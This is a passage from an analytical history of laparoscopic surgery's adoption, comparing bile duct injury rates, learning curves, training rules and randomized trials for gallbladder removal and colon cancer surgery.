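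Four years later, Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, analyzed 8,839 operations by 55 of the Club's members. They used regression, which estimates how the chance of an injury changes with several factors at once, and found that the surgeon's experience was the only significant factor. Their model predicted a 1.7% risk of injury in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the 50th. There were only 15 injuries in all, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Moore and Bennett suggested that hospitals might require surgeons to get beyond the early part of the curve before awarding them privileges. Surgeons would then have to do their first cases under supervision.

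Members of a surgical club who agree to share their results may be better than average, so counts from a wider range of surgeons are a useful check. For *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), Deziel, Millikan and colleagues wrote to the heads of surgery at 4,292 American hospitals and received 1,750 replies, covering 77,604 operations. They reported an average injury rate of 0.6%, but the 365 injuries amount to 0.47% of all the operations. The higher figure is presumably an average across hospitals that gives small and large ones equal weight. Surgeons recognized only half of the injuries during the operation. Six in ten hospitals did not reply, and department heads may not have known about every injury, especially if the patient went elsewhere for the repair. Gibbs and Auerbach thought the survey probably underestimated the true rate.

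The Belgian survey was anonymous, which removed one motive for hiding injuries, but it too relied on surgeons looking back over their own cases. Gigot and colleagues give the injury rate as 0.5%, although their 65 injuries among 9,959 patients is 0.65%.

An audit in the west of Scotland avoided much of this difficulty. Richardson, Bell and Fullarton (1996), in *Incidence and nature of bile duct injuries following laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, report that 48 surgeons in 19 hospitals submitted their cases as they did them, from September 1990 to September 1995. The data were 98.3% complete, and independent reviewers examined every injury. Bile duct injuries occurred in 37 of 5,913 operations, or 0.6%. Severe inflammation, unusual anatomy or a poor view contributed to only 13 of the injuries, which fits the evidence from Way and colleagues' videotapes that surgeons can misread an ordinary-looking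 operation.

All five sources found a lower rate with more experience, but they disagree about the size of the fall.

| Source | Bile duct injuries with less experience | Bile duct injuries with more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Surgeons Club | 2.2% (each group's first 13 patients) | 0.1% (later patients) |
| Moore and Bennett | 1.7% (surgeon's first case, predicted) | 0.17% (surgeon's 50th case, predicted) |
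| Deziel and colleagues | 0.65% (hospitals with fewer than 100 cases) | 0.42% (hospitals with more than 100) |
| Gigot and colleagues | 1.3% (surgeons with fewer than 50 cases) | 0.35% (surgeons with more) |
| Richardson and colleagues | 0.8% (worst year) | 0.4% (final year) |

The Club's two studies show the risk falling to the level of open surgery within a few dozen cases. In the three broader counts, the risk fell by a third to three quarters but stayed above that level. Part of the difference arises because hospital and regional figures understate how fast an individual surgeon improves. A hospital with more than 100 cases, or a region in its fifth year, may still have surgeons doing their first. But the Scottish audit also recorded each surgeon's own experience, and half of the injuries there happened after the surgeon had done about 50 cases or more, including one after 247.

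### Injuries after two hundred cases

If inexperience caused most of the injuries, they should have become rare once surgeons had learned the operation. Archer and colleagues (2001), in *Bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, tested this by sending an anonymous questionnaire to 3,657 American surgeons, and 45% replied. They compared two groups. The older surgeons had finished training by 1990 and learned the keyhole operation afterwards, mostly during the period of weekend courses. The younger surgeons had finished between 1992 and 1998 and learned it as residents, supervised by experienced surgeons.

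In the older group, 40% of the injuries happened in a surgeon's first 50 cases, compared with 22% in the younger group. The older surgeons were also 39% more likely to report at least one injury, after adjusting for the number of operations they had done. Learning under supervision seems to have prevented some early injuries, though the younger surgeons also started later, when the profession knew more about the danger.

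The share of injuries that happened after a surgeon's first 200 operations was similar in the two groups, about 30% for the older group and 33% for the younger. Archer and colleagues concluded that at least a third of injuries were unrelated to inexperience and might reflect fundamental errors in the way American surgeons did the operation.

This finding is consistent with a learning curve, because the share of injuries that come late depends on how many operations surgeons do late in their careers. Suppose a surgeon does 1,000 operations and injures 0.5% of the first 200 patients, which is one injury. If the rate then falls to an eighth of that, the other 800 operations will produce half an injury on average. A third of the injuries will have come after the 200th case, although the risk per operation has dropped by almost 90%.

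The survey is therefore compatible with a steep learning curve, but it shows that better training for beginners could not have prevented all the injuries, because the risk levels off above zero. The perceptual account helps to explain why some risk remains. Practice teaches a surgeon what the ducts usually look like, but in a few patients the wrong duct looks just like the right one usually does. The psychologist James Reason, whom Way and colleagues quote, wrote that automatic perception tends to "err in the direction of the familiar and the expected", and a surgeon who has done 500 uneventful operations has a strong expectation of what comes next. Supervision and practice could shorten the early, dangerous part of the curve, but to reduce the risk that remained after it, surgeons had to change how they identified the duct.

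### Whether the rate returned to that of open surgery

The injury rate has probably fallen by about half since the early 1990s. MacFadyen and colleagues, in *Bile duct injury after laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, counted 561 major injuries in 114,005 American operations from 1989 to 1995, or 0.5%. Pucher and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and found that the average reported rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in the early 2010s. The later rate is almost as low as that of open surgery, but the downward trend disappeared when they adjusted for differences between the studies, such as the type of hospital and the proportion of emergency operations. Nearly a third of the studies gave no figure for bile duct injury, and the analysis found statistical signs of selective publication. They also cite a national survey in Japan that found a rate of 0.66% and little change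 over a decade.

Reported injury rates also depend on what researchers count as an injury. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, a meta-analysis, lists one American study with a rate of 0.12% and another, from overlapping years, with a rate of 2.57%. Differences in how surgeons operated could hardly explain a gap that wide.

The lowest figures come from studies that count only the worst injuries. El-Dhuwaib, Slavin and colleagues (2016), in *Bile duct reconstruction following laparoscopic cholecystectomy in England*, followed 572,223 patients who had the operation between 2001 and 2013 and found that 0.09% needed their bile duct rebuilt within a year. They left out patients with cancer or bile duct stones, and their method could not detect injuries that surgeons treated more simply.

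The Swedish study *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy* defined injury much more broadly, as any damage to the bile ducts except the cystic duct, and found rates of 0.3% in planned operations and 0.4% in urgent ones. Surgeons who did few operations a year caused more injuries in planned surgery, so regular practice seems to matter even after the first 50 cases. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a recent rate of 0.23% among American Medicare patients, and a rate about three times as high with surgical robots. For keyhole surgery, the rate ranged from 0.15% in the lowest-risk patients to 0.33% in the highest-risk.

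By the broader definitions, keyhole surgery still causes more bile duct injuries than the 0.1% to 0.2% accepted for open surgery. It is harder to say whether it also causes more severe injuries. Richardson and colleagues put major injuries at 0.3% in the Scottish audit and judged this similar to earlier reports of open surgery. McMahon's review suggests that keyhole surgery does cause more of them, since only one of the eight patients whose treatment it describes from the smaller open series needed the duct rebuilt. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024), a study of referrals to a specialist unit in Queensland, also cites large studies suggesting that keyhole injuries are more severe.

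Researchers can no longer fairly compare the injury risks of keyhole and open gallbladder surgery using current patients. Surgeons now keep the open operation mainly for difficult cases, including those in which they have had to abandon the keyhole approach, so its current injury rate is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary patient.

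## 1990 to 1996: training rules, trials and the overall balance

### The voluntary rules of 1990

In March 1990, four months after the first formal course in Nashville, Alfred Cuschieri, George Berci and a colleague warned in an editorial that, without restraint and proper training, there would be more "catastrophic complications or even death". *Surgical societies seek control of the "laparoscopic revolution"* (Tang, 2021) describes how the professional societies responded over the next few months.

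In May 1990 the board of SAGES recommended conditions for granting privileges in laparoscopic general surgery. Applicants should already have credentials in diagnostic laparoscopy, which means looking inside the abdomen without operating. They should also have trained with an experienced surgeon or taken a course with hands-on practice, and have watched an experienced surgeon do a laparoscopic operation. SAGES added that a short course without supervised practice was no substitute, but it said only that proctoring "may be desirable". A surgeon could therefore meet every condition without having removed a patient's gallbladder under supervision.

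In June the American College of Surgeons (1990) recommended limiting the operation to surgeons qualified to do the open version, since only they could treat the complications. This would exclude gynecologists and gastroenterologists, who already knew how to use scopes, but not general surgeons who had just taken a weekend course.

Neither society could enforce its advice on hospitals, which were earning money from the operation. Tang quotes a 1992 *Los Angeles Times* report that credentialing committees often included doctors who wanted to perform the operation, or their close colleagues, so members could be deciding whether they or their colleagues would earn money from it.

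Insurers also had some power over the operation, because many at first considered it experimental and were reluctant to pay for it. Douglas Olsen told Tang that he won over one insurance executive by agreeing to keep patients overnight. Insurers paid for hospital stays by the day, and one night cost them much less than the three to five nights that followed open surgery. Tang does not say whether any insurer also set conditions on the surgeon's training.

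### New York's order

New York State acted two years after the SAGES statement. Since the fall of 1990, its hospitals had reported 128 incidents involving keyhole gallbladder removal, including six deaths. In one case, a surgeon who had learned the technique in a one-day seminar punctured a 66-year-old woman's aorta, and she bled to death. In another case, a surgeon injured a 42-year-old woman's bowel. Her hospital had no record that the surgeon had any laparoscopic training, and it set its first requirements for the operation five months later.

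*Complications after Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bernard and Hartman, 1993) reports that seven unusual and severe complications first alarmed state health department officials, who then tabulated every incident hospitals had reported. They found injuries to the great vessels of the abdomen as well as more major bile duct injuries, and estimated that serious injury might be about 15 times as common as in open surgery. That is far higher than the two- to fivefold increase in bile duct injuries that other sources suggest. The difference may be partly due to the inclusion of injuries to large blood vessels, and hospitals may also have been quicker to report harm from a new operation than from an old one.

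On June 12, 1992, the department told hospitals to give privileges only to surgeons who had assisted in five or more of the operations and then performed at least ten under supervision. Tang describes this as a mandate, while Bernard and Hartman call it a memorandum "advising" hospitals. The department also reminded hospital trustees that they had to keep the risks no higher than those of open surgery. Whether or not the memorandum was binding, it came from a state agency and set numbers that a committee could check. SAGES had not set such numbers in 1990.

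Frederick Greene, the new president of SAGES, called the order a "wake-up call" and warned surgeons that the state and federal governments would police them if they did not police themselves. SAGES conceded that not all hospitals had adopted its guidelines, and in October it approved stricter ones. Applicants now needed privileges in the equivalent open operation, experience as first assistant to a surgeon with laparoscopic privileges, and proctoring by an experienced laparoscopic surgeon. During the training course, they also had to complete the whole operation on an animal to the course director's satisfaction.

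### The NIH conference

In September 1992, between the New York order and the new SAGES rules, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, brought together an independent panel to judge the evidence. The panel heard two days of presentations and then wrote the NIH's *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1992). It drew on data from more than 200,000 open operations and more than 100,000 keyhole ones, and arrived at these estimates:

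| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| All complications | 4% to 8% | 2% to 5% |
| Days in the hospital | 3 to 7 | 1 to 2 |
| Days of disability | 20 to 40 | 7 to 14 |
| Insurer's payment (Washington, D.C., area) | $10,834 | $8,739 |

The panel concluded that keyhole surgery was safe and effective for most patients with symptoms, and that its rate of bile duct injury, though higher, was low enough to justify choosing it.

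The panel acknowledged that the evidence was weak. There were no well-controlled studies, and the panel thought there were unlikely to be any because patients would not give up the most "advanced" treatment. Surgeons had operated on easier cases first, so the overall complication rates were not a fair comparison. Nobody had followed patients for long, although a damaged duct may take months or years to narrow. The panel also noticed that several major centers reporting few injuries of their own were receiving more and more injured patients from other hospitals. It inferred that published figures understated the harm, more so for keyhole surgery than for open surgery.

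The panel asked for a central register of every keyhole gallbladder removal and its complications, strict rules on training and competence, and similar guidelines for other new operations. The American College of Surgeons' *Statement on Laparoscopic and Thoracoscopic Procedures* later made the more modest proposal that each hospital keep a registry of every surgeon's experience with these operations. This would help a committee judge experience, but it would be a poor way to detect a rare injury. A hospital doing 200 gallbladder removals a year at an injury rate of 0.5% would average one injury a year across all its surgeons.

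### Whether the rules prevented injuries

No direct evidence shows that New York's order or the SAGES guidelines reduced injuries, and both came too late to help many of the first patients. The NIH panel estimated that more than 15,000 surgeons had already received some training by September 1992. Most of the surgeons whose early cases the rules might have made safer had already done those cases.

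Even a fall in New York's injury rate after 1992 would have been hard to interpret. In the west of Scotland, the rate halved between its worst year and 1995, and surgeons' growing experience could explain that fall without an order like New York's. In *Laparoscopic General Surgery*, an overview written on behalf of SAGES, Deziel (1995) still considered it unknown whether bile duct injuries had peaked.

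The best evidence for New York's requirement of ten supervised operations is a small Japanese study that Yamashita and two colleagues published in 1994. In that study, surgeons trained this way had major complications a quarter as often as those with less supervision. Gibbs and Auerbach add that the less supervised surgeons did worse particularly during their first ten operations, when supervision should help most.

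Gibbs and Auerbach found a similar pattern among urologists who had taken a two-day laparoscopy seminar. Those who started operating without further training were three times as likely to report at least one complication as those who sought more. But the surgeons who sought more may simply have been more careful.

Supervising a surgeon's first ten cases would also have covered only the steepest part of the learning curve. Moore and Bennett's model predicted that 90% of a surgeon's bile duct injuries would happen in the first 30 operations, and the surgeon would have done the last 20 of those operations alone. The lasting solution was to teach the operation during residency. By the late 1990s, graduating American surgeons had typically done more than 50 keyhole gallbladder removals under supervision.

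Lawsuits also came after the harm. An association of malpractice insurers, cited by Tang, counted 35 claims for bile duct injury in open operations between 1985 and 1990, and 189 in keyhole operations between 1990 and 1993. Claims per year rose at least sevenfold, much more than the injury rate did. Patients may have been quicker to sue over an operation that newspapers had presented as minor, or their injuries may have been worse.

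### Why the Cologne group gave up its trial

By September 1991, surgeons had published many case series but no randomized comparison. An editorial in *The Lancet* expressed regret that a new operation was becoming standard after evaluations that "would never pass muster for a new drug".

One group, Hans Troidl's department at the University of Cologne, had tried to do better. It began offering keyhole gallbladder removal in October 1989. Troidl firmly believed in randomized trials, which was rare among surgeons of the time, and he and his colleagues, led by Edmund Neugebauer, planned to compare the new operation with the open one.

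The group ran into the timing problem that Buxton's law describes. They needed experience with the operation before they could decide which outcomes to measure, and by the time they had it, they doubted that there was still equipoise. Meanwhile, publicity about the first German operations had brought many more gallstone patients to the clinic, but these patients wanted the keyhole operation and would accept nothing else. The group dropped randomization and instead observed how patients did.

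Neugebauer and his colleagues argued that it is "quite wrong" for surgeons to join a trial unless they truly do not know the answer. In 1990 surgeons could see that patients went home sooner, but they did not know how many bile ducts they would injure, so they could still be uncertain which operation was better overall.

### How McGill completed one

The first randomized trial of the operation to be completed took place mainly in Montreal and began as a proposal to study lithotripsy, which breaks up gallstones with shock waves. Alan Barkun, a gastroenterologist at McGill University, had gone to France in 1988 to learn the technique, but when he returned in 1990 he found that interest in it had collapsed. He and his twin brother Jeffrey, a surgeon who had spent a year with Troidl in Cologne, wrote a second proposal in a weekend to add keyhole surgery to the trial. They expected that within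 a year or two nobody would agree to take part in such a trial.

Jonathan Meakins, the head of surgery, set up a registry that recorded 1,278 keyhole gallbladder removals by 12 surgeons at four Montreal hospitals. The investigators used it to see when each surgeon's results leveled off. Surgeons could join the trial only after at least 30 keyhole operations, twice the total number of assisted and supervised cases that New York later required. This largely removed the objection that an early trial would measure inexperience. The trial compared keyhole surgery with a "mini" open operation, done through a smaller cut than usual.

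The trial also depended on patients having few other places to get the keyhole operation. The investigators believed that their clinic was the only one in the area offering it, so they could offer it only to patients who agreed to randomization. Gerald Fried, one of the McGill surgeons, told Tang that in the United States such patients would have gone to another hospital. Instrument makers also served American customers first. Harvey Sigman, another Montreal surgeon, remembered booking patients for when he could borrow a set of instruments that traveled across Canada, and canceling when a piece broke.

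Even so, seven of the 32 patients assigned to the mini operation withdrew after learning which group they were in, compared with one in the keyhole group. The investigators stopped the trial before reaching their planned number of patients because recruitment had become too difficult. They reported in *The Lancet* in November 1992 that keyhole patients recovered 1.77 times as fast.

Surgeons in Glasgow and Aberdeen replied that the data "hardly justify" the conclusion, given the small sample and the trouble with randomization. Jeffrey Barkun answered that the trial was large enough to show a difference in recovery, and that recruiting more patients would have been hard to justify ethically. He had a fair point about recovery, but the trial could show almost nothing about bile duct injury. By the rule of three, finding no injuries in a group of 30 patients rules out only injury rates above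 about 10%.

Sigman contributed only a few patients because he objected to the terms. He thought it was coercion to refuse people "an operation that we already knew was a good operation" unless they joined a trial. His objection is strongest if the surgeon does know that one operation is better, because withholding it to fill a trial uses the patient's need as leverage. If the balance of benefit and harm is unknown and there are too few instruments for everyone, assigning the operation by chance is at least as fair as giving it to whoever asks first, and everyone still gets a treatment that works. Montreal fits both descriptions to some degree, because by 1991 the gain in recovery was fairly clear but the risk to the bile duct was not. Sigman's practice also shows that the clinic had less of a monopoly than it believed, so some patients could refuse the trial and still have the keyhole operation.

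A larger trial was possible in Britain, where surgeons were still divided. In 1992 Andrew McMahon and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 200 British surgeons and found that 58% thought a randomized trial necessary and 31% thought it unethical. Their own trial randomized 302 patients between August 1991 and March 1993, again to keyhole surgery or a small cut. It favored keyhole surgery but was also far too small to measure bile duct injuries. A trial in Hong Kong stopped early for lack of equipoise.

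In both the Montreal and British trials, patients' expectations, as well as the surgery itself, could have affected their convalescence. Majeed and colleagues in Sheffield tested this in a trial of 200 patients, published in 1996. They put identical dressings on everyone so that neither the patients nor the ward staff knew which operation each patient had received. They found no significant difference in hospital stay or recovery. Much of laparoscopic surgery's advantage over open surgery may therefore have come from avoiding a long cut, which surgeons could also have done without a laparoscope.

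None of these trials affected how fast the operation spread. Alan Barkun recalled that when the McGill results appeared, people said "Oh, that's nice", because everyone was already convinced. Fried was proud of the trial but thought the large registries had taught surgeons more.

### Safer operations, and more of them

As patients became more willing to have their gallbladders out, surgeons removed many more of them. Steiner, Bass and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland*, used discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. Gallbladder removals rose by 28%, from 1.69 per 1,000 residents a year in the late 1980s to 2.17 in 1992. Over about the same period, the share of patients who died in the hospital fell by a third, from 0.84% to 0.56%, but the total number of deaths did not change significantly.

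After keyhole surgery was introduced, each patient's risk of death was lower, but more people had the operation. Multiplying the operation rate by the death rate per operation gives about 14 deaths per million residents a year before keyhole surgery and 12 after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The lower risk was partly due to healthier patients, not only the new technique. Keyhole patients were younger than open-surgery patients and less likely to have an inflamed gallbladder. If the additional 28% of patients had been so healthy that none of them died, and nothing had changed for anyone else, the death rate would still have fallen from 0.84% to 0.66%, which is nearly two thirds of the drop that Steiner and colleagues observed.

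The benefit of the additional operations depends on who had them. The NIH panel had insisted that the new technique should not expand the reasons for removing a gallbladder. Most people with gallstones never have symptoms, so surgery exposes them to risk for little gain. Once the pain starts, it usually comes back, and removing the gallbladder cures it in nearly 90% of patients with typical attacks. Deziel thought that patients and their doctors had become willing to accept surgery for milder symptoms, and José Escarce and colleagues titled a 1995 paper on the trend *Falling cholecystectomy thresholds since the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. If most of the additional patients were like the New Jersey mother who had put up with attacks for eight years, the increase was largely beneficial. The Maryland totals do not show how badly these patients had been suffering, so they cannot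 be used to determine whether it was.

### Whether surgeons adopted it too fast

The case that fast adoption was right on balance rests on how many people benefited. At the midpoints of the NIH panel's ranges, keyhole surgery caused one additional bile duct injury for every 400 patients and spared each patient about 20 days of disability, or roughly 21 years across all 400. The panel found no increase in deaths, and a long delay would have left hundreds of thousands of people a year with a slower recovery. The Sheffield trial weakens this case to the extent that surgeons could have achieved the same recovery with a smaller cut, but few American surgeons were offering that operation.

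But patients could have had most of this benefit with fewer injuries. If supervising each surgeon's first ten operations had lowered the risk of bile duct injury in those cases from 1.5% to 0.5%, it would have prevented 1,500 injuries across 15,000 surgeons. These injury rates are only illustrative, though close to what the early studies found.

The number of supervisors could have grown quickly, although the practical objection at the time was that there were too few experienced surgeons to supervise everyone else. If 20 surgeons were competent at the start of 1990, and every competent surgeon took ten newcomers a year through ten cases each, there would have been more than 15,000 competent surgeons by the end of 1992. The unsupervised spread took about as long. At half that pace, training the same number would have taken just under four years. The faster pace would have required each competent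 surgeon to supervise two operations a week, often at a rival's hospital, and few would have done so without pay or a rule requiring it. Patients who could not wait could still have had the open operation.

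## 1991 to 2013: keyhole surgery for colon cancer, held back until trials reported

Surgeons described the first keyhole colectomy, the removal of part of the colon, in 1991. They had the same cameras and instruments used for keyhole gallbladder surgery, and many had just learned to use them. Yet in 2002, only 1.8% of Medicare patients who had a colectomy for colon cancer had keyhole surgery, according to *Laparoscopic versus open colectomy for colon cancer in an older population*. Keyhole surgery had accounted for at least 80% of gallbladder removals four years after the first journal report of the technique.

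### Tumors at the instrument sites

Soon after the first operations, surgeons began reporting that cancer had grown back in the abdominal wall, at the small wounds made for the instruments. *Minimally Invasive Surgery for Colorectal Cancer* (Holder-Murray and Dozois, 2011) cites one series in which this happened to 21% of patients. After open surgery, cancer returned in the wound in less than 1% of patients. Surgeons suspected poor technique, but also the carbon dioxide used to inflate the abdomen, which might scatter loose cancer cells even if the surgeon's technique was perfect.

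Nobody knew how common these recurrences were. *Commentary (Beart/Ortega): Role of Laparoscopic Techniques in Colorectal Cancer Surgery* reported in 1995 that only one published report gave the total number of operations, and its rate was under 2%. The surgeons planning an American trial then checked 372 of their own patients to see whether it was safe to go ahead, and found a rate of 1.1%, according to the oncology news site CancerNetwork. That is about four patients, so the true rate could have been as high as 2.7%, but not plausibly 21%. The 2012 SAGES guideline cites a pooled count of 38 recurrences among 5,225 patients, or 0.7%, which is similar to the rate after open surgery.

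The early alarm was therefore greatly exaggerated. Selective reporting, which had made keyhole gallbladder surgery look safer than it was, probably made keyhole colon cancer surgery look more dangerous than it was, because a tumor in a puncture wound was unusual enough to merit a case report.

Ota and Nelson, two surgeons involved in the American trial, gave other reasons to worry about cancer patients. The surgeon could no longer feel the liver for signs of spread and might remove too little of the tissue containing the lymph nodes.

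### The 1994 statement and an objection

In 1994 the American Society of Colon and Rectal Surgeons said that the "absence of 5-year data makes it premature to endorse this procedure", as quoted in MDedge's *Patients Do Better With Laparoscopic Colectomy*. A guide to the technique by Elftmann, Nelson and colleagues (1994) shows that leading surgeons used keyhole surgery for most benign conditions, such as polyps and diverticular disease. In cancer they reserved it for trials and for relieving symptoms in patients whose disease had already spread.

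Surgeons could therefore learn the operation without putting anyone's cure at risk, but it still harmed some patients. Holder-Murray and Dozois cite an early series in benign disease in which 18% of patients had serious complications, including accidental holes in the bowel and leaks where the surgeon had rejoined it.

In *Commentary (Olsen): Role of Laparoscopic Techniques in Colorectal Cancer Surgery*, Olsen objected to confining keyhole cancer operations to trials. Olsen argued that surgeons already knew how to remove a colon cancer properly and that keyhole surgery changed only how they reached it, so removing the same tissue should give the same results. The real uncertainty was whether the average surgeon could remove the same tissue this way, and Olsen thought careful credentialing and a registry open to every surgeon would settle that better than a trial. Restricting the operation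 to trials would also exclude community surgeons, who had done much of the pioneering work. If surgeons had followed similar advice about gallbladder surgery in 1990, Olsen wrote, "we would still be awaiting the acceptance of laparoscopic cholecystectomy".

Olsen was right that a trial with selected surgeons cannot measure what average surgeons achieve. But the argument from identical technique did not settle whether keyhole surgery was safe, because the gas and instruments might spread cancer even when the surgeon removed the right tissue. A registry could not easily have settled that either. English surgeons later chose healthier patients with earlier cancers for keyhole surgery, and if American surgeons had done the same, a registry would have made the operation look better than it was. Ota and Nelson thought that saving three or four days in the hospital would not justify compromising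 control of the cancer.

### The COST trial

The National Cancer Institute paid for the American trial, called Clinical Outcomes of Surgical Therapy (COST). Between 1995 and 2001, investigators at 48 hospitals in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 872 patients with curable colon cancer to open or keyhole surgery. They excluded patients with cancer of the rectum or of the transverse colon, the part that crosses the upper abdomen. Sixty-six surgeons took part, according to the five-year report, *Laparoscopic Colectomy for Cancer Is Not Inferior to Open Surgery*, and all of them had to earn credentials for the trial. The investigators videotaped the operations.

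COST was a noninferiority trial, designed to test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to the old one rather than better. Its main measure was the time until the cancer returned. The first results on recurrence and survival appeared in 2004, after a median follow-up of 4.4 years.

| | Open | Keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 18% | 16% |
| Alive at three years | 85% | 86% |
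| Cancer returned in a surgical wound | under 1% | under 1% |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 5 days |
| Median time on injected narcotics | 4 days | 3 days |

The hazard ratio for recurrence, which compares the rates at which cancer came back in the two groups, was 0.86 in favor of keyhole surgery, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.17. To see what the upper limit means for patients, apply it to the 82% of open-surgery patients who were free of recurrence at three years:

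1 − 0.82^1.17 ≈ 0.21

So at worst, keyhole surgery might have raised the three-year recurrence rate from 18% to about 21%. MDedge reports that after a median follow-up of seven years, 75% of the keyhole patients and 77% of the open-surgery patients were alive, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A trial of this size could answer the main question because colon cancer recurrence is common, unlike bile duct injury. COST could not have detected a small increase in wound recurrences, but it could easily rule out a rate near 21%.

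The operation was hard even for these surgeons. They had to switch to open surgery in 21% of keyhole cases, and *Current state of the art in laparoscopic colorectal surgery for cancer* reports that this rate did not fall during the trial. The 66 surgeons shared about 430 keyhole patients over six or seven years, so each averaged about one trial case a year.

Two European trials had results similar to COST's for colon cancer. The British trial, CLASICC, randomized 794 patients between 1996 and 2002, and *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery* reports similar recurrence rates in the keyhole and open surgery groups after ten years. CLASICC's keyhole results were less reassuring for rectal cancer. After one common rectal operation, surgeons had left cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 12% of keyhole patients and 6% of open surgery patients, though the difference could have been due to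 chance and did not lead to more recurrences. The other trial, COLOR, ran at 29 hospitals and accepted only teams that had done at least 20 keyhole colectomies and whose recorded technique had passed review.

### Experience requirements after COST

The COST investigators proposed that hospitals grant credentials for the operation only to surgeons who met specific qualifications and followed standard procedures, because they did not want other surgeons to take the result as permission to start. No such system existed when the trial reported, according to Washington University's *Laproscopic colon cancer surgery is effective and less invasive* (2004), which also records that the colorectal society later adopted the proposal. SAGES endorsed the society's statement.

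The usual benchmark of 20 earlier keyhole colon operations came from the trials, some of which had required that much experience of their surgeons. It made sense to ask the same of other surgeons, since the trials had shown equivalent results only for experienced ones. But SAGES cites studies suggesting that proficiency takes at least 50 operations. Hospitals still decided which surgeons to credential, as they had with gallbladder surgery in 1990. The societies were in a stronger position this time because they set their conditions before most surgeons had taken up the operation.

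### England's restriction and training program

In England, NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments to provide. In December 2000 it recommended open surgery for colorectal cancer and said surgeons should use the keyhole method only within a randomized trial. NICE's *Laparoscopic surgery for the treatment of colorectal cancer (appraisal consultation document)* restates this rule.

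NICE's *Laparoscopic surgery for colorectal cancer* reversed this in August 2006, after a review of 19 randomized trials. Keyhole surgery took 40 minutes longer than open surgery and shortened the hospital stay by 2.6 days, with no significant difference in survival or recurrence. It also cost about £263 more per patient. At £30,000 for a year in full health, that extra cost would be justified if the operation was worth about three more days of full health to the patient, and the committee thought the quicker recovery probably was worth that much. It required surgeons performing the operation to have appropriate training and to do it often enough to stay competent.

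Some surgeons had not waited for the guidance to change. *The influence of NICE guidance on the uptake of laparoscopic surgery* (2009) found that use in England had already been climbing for three years. Byrne, Vincent and Faiz (2018), in *Inequalities in Implementation and Different Outcomes*, counted 1,810 planned keyhole operations for colorectal cancer between April 2003 and March 2006. CLASICC had stopped recruiting in 2002, so most of these patients were probably not in a trial. Even so, keyhole surgery made up only 8.2% of planned operations in the year to March 2006.

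The next problem was teaching surgeons already in practice. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* puts the learning curve of a self-taught surgeon at 150 to 200 colorectal cases. The national training program, LAPCO, began in 2008 to shorten that curve. It offered established colorectal surgeons courses and workshops, then provided a mentor for their operations on patients. It also trained the trainers.

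*Supervised training of laparoscopic colorectal cancer resections* describes how this worked at a center that followed the LAPCO framework. Surgeons who could already do the open cancer operation first practiced on animal tissue or cadavers. They then operated on patients with a trainer assisting, and learned the procedure as a series of defined steps. The study matched supervised cases with similar unsupervised ones and found that short- and long-term outcomes were no worse. *Acquiring Advanced Laparoscopic Colectomy Skills*, a review, found that supervised operations took longer but carried about the same risks as operations by experts. Trainers may have given their trainees easier cases, and matching only partly corrects for that. Still, the trainees' inexperience does not seem to have harmed these patients, as surgeons' inexperience had harmed many early gallbladder patients.

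National figures show no early surge in deaths as the operation spread. The table uses data from Byrne and colleagues on planned operations.

| Year | Share done by keyhole | Deaths within 30 days, keyhole | Deaths within 30 days, open | Reoperations, keyhole | Reoperations, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2005–06 | 8.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
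| 2008–09 | 31.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2011–12 | 50.8% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Death rates were lower partly because keyhole patients had fewer other illnesses. Yet for most of the decade surgeons reoperated more often after keyhole surgery than after open surgery, which is more troubling given that the keyhole patients were healthier. The randomized trials had given no reason to expect this. Byrne and colleagues suggest that surgeons outside the trials were less skilled, or that surgeons new to the technique were quicker to investigate a possible complication.

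It is hard to say how much of the record is due to LAPCO. *Preceptorship in robotic colorectal surgery* credits the program with wider adoption, fewer complications and shorter stays. But keyhole surgery's share was already growing by almost eight percentage points a year before 2008, and it grew by about seven a year over the next four years. Taylor, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Population-based study of laparoscopic colorectal cancer surgery 2006–2008*, found that some hospitals attempted no keyhole operations while others used the method for up to two thirds of patients. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 15% of keyhole cases, while many expert units reported under 5%. In Byrne and colleagues' data, that rate stayed near 14% to the end, perhaps because new surgeons kept joining.

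### Why surgeons waited

The difficulty of the operation probably did most to slow its adoption. Holder-Murray and Dozois cite an analysis in which keyhole operations made up only 3% of American colectomies in 2000. That figure appears to include operations for benign disease, where nobody feared spreading cancer and no society had asked surgeons to wait. They say adoption was still slow after the trials had reported, and they blame the learning curve and a lack of formal training beyond one-day courses.

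Fear of spreading cancer also mattered, especially in getting the trials started. Surgeons had occasionally cut bile ducts long before keyhole surgery, so they could blame a new injury on bad luck or a careless colleague. A tumor growing out of a puncture wound directly implicated the new method. It also suggested that an operation meant to cure cancer might spread it, so even enthusiasts could accept that they didn't yet know whether the method was safe. COST therefore had equipoise, or real uncertainty about which operation was better, which the gallbladder trials had lacked.

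Specialist control explains less of the delay than it appears to. The colorectal society had no more legal power over hospitals in 1994 than SAGES had in 1990, and some English surgeons ignored NICE's rule. But the specialists could offer American surgeons an alternative. Those who wanted to do the operation on curable cancers could join a funded trial through the existing network of cancer research groups.

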